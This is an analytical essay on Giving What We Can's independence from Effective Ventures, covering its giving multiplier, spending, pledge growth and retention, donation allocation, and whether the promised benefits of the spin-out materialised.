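Most of the movement can't avoid this risk, according to an argument made on the EA Forum about two years after FTX's collapse. Open Philanthropy provided about 89% of the movement's funding in 2023, by one estimate there. If so, the average organisation, weighted by budget, must get about 89% of its money from Open Philanthropy unless it can attract donors from outside the movement. A few organisations can rely on it less, but only if others rely on it more. Committed members of the movement could realistically donate at most $25 million to $50 million a year, according to the same argument, compared with nearly $1 billion from Open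 Philanthropy.

This is a good argument about the movement as a whole, but it is weaker for GWWC. The estimate allowed only $15 million for individual donors, while a commenter calculated that about $34 million had gone through GWWC's platform alone in the previous year, including one gift of around $10 million. The commenter also thought that most of GWWC's donors didn't consider themselves part of the movement. GWWC needs a few million dollars a year and already has contact with thousands of regular donors. Small donors could plausibly replace much of what Open Philanthropy gives GWWC, though they couldn't replace its funding everywhere.

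Asking donors to fund Giving What We Can itself is difficult. The organisation worried that promoting itself too strongly would look like recommending itself, which could damage trust in effective giving more widely. Its transparency page also lists advantages of large foundations, which can assess its work in depth and save it from spending time on fundraising or charging fees on the platform.

Donations to GWWC can also reduce what its recommended charities receive. When a donor adds $10 for GWWC to a $100 gift, the recommended charity loses nothing if the donor would otherwise have spent the $10 on themselves. But many people who have taken the 10% Pledge have a fixed giving budget, so their $10 may come out of what the charity would have received.

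## What did independence cost, and what followed from it?

Giving What We Can (GWWC) uses a "giving multiplier" to estimate how much value it causes to reach highly effective charities for each dollar it spends on itself. The multiplier fell from 30x for 2020–2022 to 6x for 2023–2024, when GWWC was preparing and completing its departure from Effective Ventures (EV). *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) attributes part of the fall to one-off costs of the spin-out, but does not give a separate figure for them.

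### How GWWC calculated the multiplier

GWWC's research team, including Whitfield, spent four months on the evaluation, using donation records and surveys of donors. The researchers were assessing their own employer, but published their calculations so that outsiders could check them.

The team valued GWWC's pledge work in two ways. One method started with the $66.7 million in donations that pledgers recorded in 2023 and 2024. This total excluded four very large donors because a survey found no evidence that GWWC had influenced people who gave on that scale. The team added 14% for unrecorded gifts, estimated that 77% of the money went to highly effective charities, and credited GWWC with causing 33% of that, or $19.3 million.

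The other method estimated future giving. The number of 10% Pledges had grown by 1,347 over the two years, and the team valued each at about $15,400 in extra donations over the pledger's lifetime. A small addition for Trial Pledges, which people take for a limited period, brought the total to $21.6 million. The team averaged the two methods' results and added $7.0 million for donations from people without pledges to get a gross value of $27.45 million.

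From this they subtracted $3.93 million for what GWWC's staff might have given to charity if they had worked elsewhere. They assumed staff would have earned twice as much and given away half of that. They also treated all of GWWC's spending as pay, so the deduction equals its total spending of $2.06 million in 2023 and $1.87 million in 2024, both in 2024 dollars.

| | Best guess | Conservative estimate | Best guess at 2020–2022 cost level |
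|---|---|---|---|
| Gross value | $27.45 million | $11.57 million | $27.45 million |
| Staff's possible giving in other jobs | −$3.93 million | −$7.85 million | −$1.52 million |
| Net value | $23.53 million | $3.72 million | $25.93 million |
| GWWC's spending | $3.93 million | $3.93 million | $1.52 million |
| Multiplier | 6.0x | 0.9x | about 17x |

The conservative estimate combines pessimistic assumptions, including that staff would have earned four times as much elsewhere. Giving What We Can (GWWC) accepts in *Our impact* that a multiplier below 1x would mean its funding could do more good if it went straight to effective charities. Whitfield thought it very unlikely that all the pessimistic assumptions were right, but acknowledged that GWWC could no longer claim a large positive effect under all reasonable assumptions. For 2020–2022, even the conservative estimate had been 9x.

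The 33% is probably the weakest number in the calculation because it relies on donors' guesses about what they would have given had they never come across GWWC. Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on GWWC's evaluations, tested a different part of the model in *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*. Grilo allowed for differences between people who pledged in different years, and one version gave a multiplier of about 8.4x. This result supports GWWC's estimate of how giving changes over time, but it can't confirm GWWC's influence on donors because it uses the same survey data.

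### How much of the fall came from leaving EV?

GWWC spent an average of about $760,000 a year in 2020–2022 and about $2 million a year in 2023–2024. At the earlier spending level, the multiplier would have been about 17x (last column of the table). This figure doesn't estimate the multiplier without the spin-out, because it removes the whole increase in spending, some of which paid for a larger team and attempts to grow, and assumes that GWWC would still have caused as much giving.

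GWWC's payments to EV for operations also rose. These were a cost of staying with its sponsor, so they should not count as a cost of independence, but Whitfield does not separate them from the spin-out costs either. If the spin-out cost $500,000, excluding it would raise the multiplier only from 6x to 7x. Even if the spin-out accounted for the whole spending increase of about $2.4 million over two years, it would not explain the difference between 17x and 30x.

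That difference has other causes. GWWC gained about 40% fewer 10% Pledges a year than in 2020–2022, and its researchers changed their methods. They had previously found that the average pledger's recorded giving stayed level or rose slightly over time, but more data showed that it fell as some people stopped recording donations. They also cut their estimate of GWWC's contribution per pledge from about $24,000 to $15,000, and excluded about $20 million from large donors without pledges because these donors said GWWC had little effect on how much they gave. Some of these changes would lower the old 30x estimate too, so GWWC's real performance fell by less than the difference between the two headline figures.

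Leaving EV also took staff time, which could have reduced the number of new pledges. Luke Freeman had warned of a setback of one to two years, but the pledge figures don't show one on that scale. New pledges were at their lowest in 2023, before the transfer, and rose by about half in 2024, while the transfer was under way. Whitfield attributes the slow growth partly to a slowdown across effective altruism and partly to GWWC not having focused on pledges until early 2024. GWWC might have grown faster without the extra work, but the aftermath of FTX's collapse probably reduced pledges more than the spin-out did.

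The multiplier recovered slightly in GWWC's first full year of independence. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* puts the multiplier at 7x, with $16 million in value at a cost of $2.3 million. GWWC spent less than its $2.7 million budget for the year, but more than it had in either 2023 or 2024. Its spending did not fall when the one-off costs ended because it chose to spend more on growth.

### Is a lower multiplier a problem?

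In the discussion of *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (Whitfield, 2026), Grilo asked whether GWWC's multiplier had fallen mainly because each new pledge now cost more. Whitfield largely agreed, but said that GWWC did not necessarily want to return to 30x. A multiplier that high probably means an organisation is passing up worthwhile ways to grow. GWWC aims to increase its total impact while keeping its multiplier above 5x.

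This is a reasonable aim, but the multiplier is an average, and a donor deciding whether to give GWWC more money needs to know what an extra dollar would achieve. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, an outside evaluator, had estimated that extra spending at GWWC was less than a fifth as productive as average spending. Grilo applied that ratio to 2023–2024 and got a multiplier of only about 1.06x for an extra dollar.

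Giving What We Can replied that it expected the figure to be much closer to the average. The average includes large fixed costs, such as running the donation platform, while most additional money goes towards finding ways to recruit pledgers. But GWWC had not modelled the effect of extra spending and did not plan to. If the effect of its higher spending since 2025 is close to the average, pledges should rise roughly in line with costs, although some results may take more than a year to appear.

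### Choices under the new boards

GWWC made its most important strategic choice before independence. In early 2024, while still legally part of EV, it began to concentrate on pledges because its 2020–2022 evaluation had found that they produced most of its impact. The new charities went much further with Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2025 strategy* (2025), which made the 10% Pledge the core of GWWC's work and set a long-term goal of one million pledgers giving $3 billion a year to high-impact charities, roughly 100 times GWWC's scale at the time.

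To make room for this, GWWC retired ten initiatives in 2025, including its Canadian and Australian arrangements. It stopped translating its website, supporting local groups and running donor lotteries, in which donors pool their money and one wins the right to decide where all of it goes. It had run 16 lotteries since 2018, with $4.7 million in winnings. GWWC guessed that the ten initiatives had used a few per cent of its resources, so the main benefit of ending them was probably to free managers' attention.

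One of the ten was Charity Elections, a programme in which school students research three charities and vote on which should receive a donation. GWWC had hosted it since 2021 but now wanted it to find a new fiscal sponsor. GWWC had just left its own sponsor and did not want to sponsor others. Its 2026 strategy rules out hosting any project unrelated to pledges.

GWWC expanded the work it kept. Its core staff grew from 10 to 16 during 2025, and it recruited executives with experience of scaling similar organisations. In 2026, it made the donation platform more central to its strategy again, because the platform makes giving easier for pledgers, directs them to charities that meet GWWC's standards, and brings in tips. It also plans to develop its own cause-specific funds, which already attract many donations from new pledgers.

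### Are more people taking the pledge and keeping it?

| Period | New 10% Pledges |
|---|---|
| 2020–2022, yearly average | About 1,200 |
| 2023 | About 600 |
| 2024 | Almost 900 |
| 2025 | 1,080 |
| 2026, target | About 1,500 |

New pledges have risen for two years in a row, but the 2025 total was still below the 2020–2022 average. GWWC had aimed for 10,000 pledgers by the end of 2024 but didn't reach that number until 2025.

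Giving What We Can wants about 40% more new pledges in 2026 than in 2025. It told forum readers that growth at this rate would put it on course for one million pledgers by 2040 (Giving What We Can, 2026). If the number of new 10% Pledges grew by 40% every year from 1,080, the total would be only about 594,000 at the end of 2040 and would pass one million in 2042, even if nobody left. Trial Pledges and other pledges also count towards the goal and could make up some of the shortfall. Sustaining 40% growth for 15 years would be harder than making up the shortfall, since new pledges grew by only 24% in 2025.

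These figures also count people who may no longer be giving. In the 2023–2024 evaluation, about 59% of pledgers recorded a donation in their first year, but only about 30% did so five years after pledging. Pledgers don't have to record donations, so some of those who don't may still be keeping their pledge. But Whitfield and the team surveyed people who hadn't recorded any and found no meaningful sign that most of them were donating. The 2025 evaluation found that people were dropping out faster than GWWC had thought.

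Grilo objected that GWWC's website described a community of almost 10,000 lifetime members without making clear how few had recorded recent donations. GWWC replied that the number was accurate because it counted people who had taken the pledge, and that it had no reliable estimate of how many were keeping it. Both points are true, but many readers would reasonably assume that most of these members were donating. GWWC has since made pledge fulfilment a priority for 2026, which may do more for charities than recruiting more pledgers.

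### Where the donations go

GWWC's 2023–2024 evaluation charts each cause's share of donations. According to Grilo's reading of the charts in *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*, global health and wellbeing received 45% of pledge donations. The remaining 55% covers all other causes, including catastrophic risks, and gifts that the researchers could not classify.

In 2020–2022, about 65% of pledge donations went to human wellbeing, 7% to animal welfare and 11% to "creating a better future", the category closest to catastrophic risks. The shares for the two periods are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed how they sampled recipients and which large donors they left out. The later figures also omit a $10 million gift to a climate fund that would have greatly changed the shares for donors without pledges.

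GWWC USA's grants provide a partial check. Siviq's copy of the 2024 tax return lists $843,128 to Longview Philanthropy's American charity for reducing existential and catastrophic risks, such as those from misaligned AI, pandemics and nuclear war. That is about 14% of the $5.94 million GWWC USA granted that year. The full share may be higher, because some of its grants to EV's US charity could have supported similar work. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) puts the share of money going to catastrophic risks across all effective giving organisations at about 30%, up from about 20% in 2024. But Open Philanthropy and GiveWell account for most of the total, so that figure is weak evidence of what GWWC's donors support.

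GWWC gives equal value to every dollar that reaches a charity it considers highly effective, so a donor who values only one cause would get a lower multiplier. Grilo's 8.4x falls to about 3.6x if only global health is counted.

### Did the promised benefits arrive?

When the spin-out was complete, Giving What We Can reported that it was already seeing several benefits. Public records confirm that each charity now has a board that oversees only GWWC's work. It is harder to tell whether this has led to better decisions. The focus on pledges began under EV, and GWWC credits its leadership team, not its boards, with the decision to retire ten initiatives.

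The separation has limited GWWC's legal risk, since it no longer shares a charity with EV's other projects. GWWC has also reduced its own risks by ending support for official local groups it couldn't properly oversee and by simplifying how it makes grants. But it still depends heavily on the effective altruism movement. Booths at the movement's conferences and partnerships with like-minded organisations produced about 30% of new pledges in 2025, so another scandal in the movement could hurt recruitment.

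Independence has made GWWC more transparent, because outsiders can now see separate accounts and lists of grants for its charities. However, these accounts still mix GWWC's own money with donations for others. GWWC didn't need independence to publish a detailed impact evaluation, since it had already done so as part of EV. In August 2024 it also reported greater internal clarity, but the only evidence for this is GWWC's own statement.

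GWWC says it now has more control over costs, which is plausible because its payments to EV had been rising and it now chooses its own suppliers. But it hasn't shown that finance, legal and HR services cost less than they did under EV. Its total spending can't show whether they do, because the team grew so much in 2025.

There is also only GWWC's word that it processes gifts faster, and it gave no processing times from before or after the move. A gift that is processed quickly may still reach the charity slowly. In 2024, GWWC began to address that delay separately by sending money directly to partner organisations that run funds, instead of vetting and paying each of their grantees itself. It expected to complete this change by autumn 2025.

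Hoeijmakers and Moore (2026) set out the limits of GWWC's work with other effective giving organisations. In a discussion of their work, one former user of GWWC's platform recalled receiving only automated receipts. The donor had stopped giving to two charities through GWWC and now gave directly to another. GWWC apologised and replied that it had begun sending more personal messages and more reports on what donations achieved.
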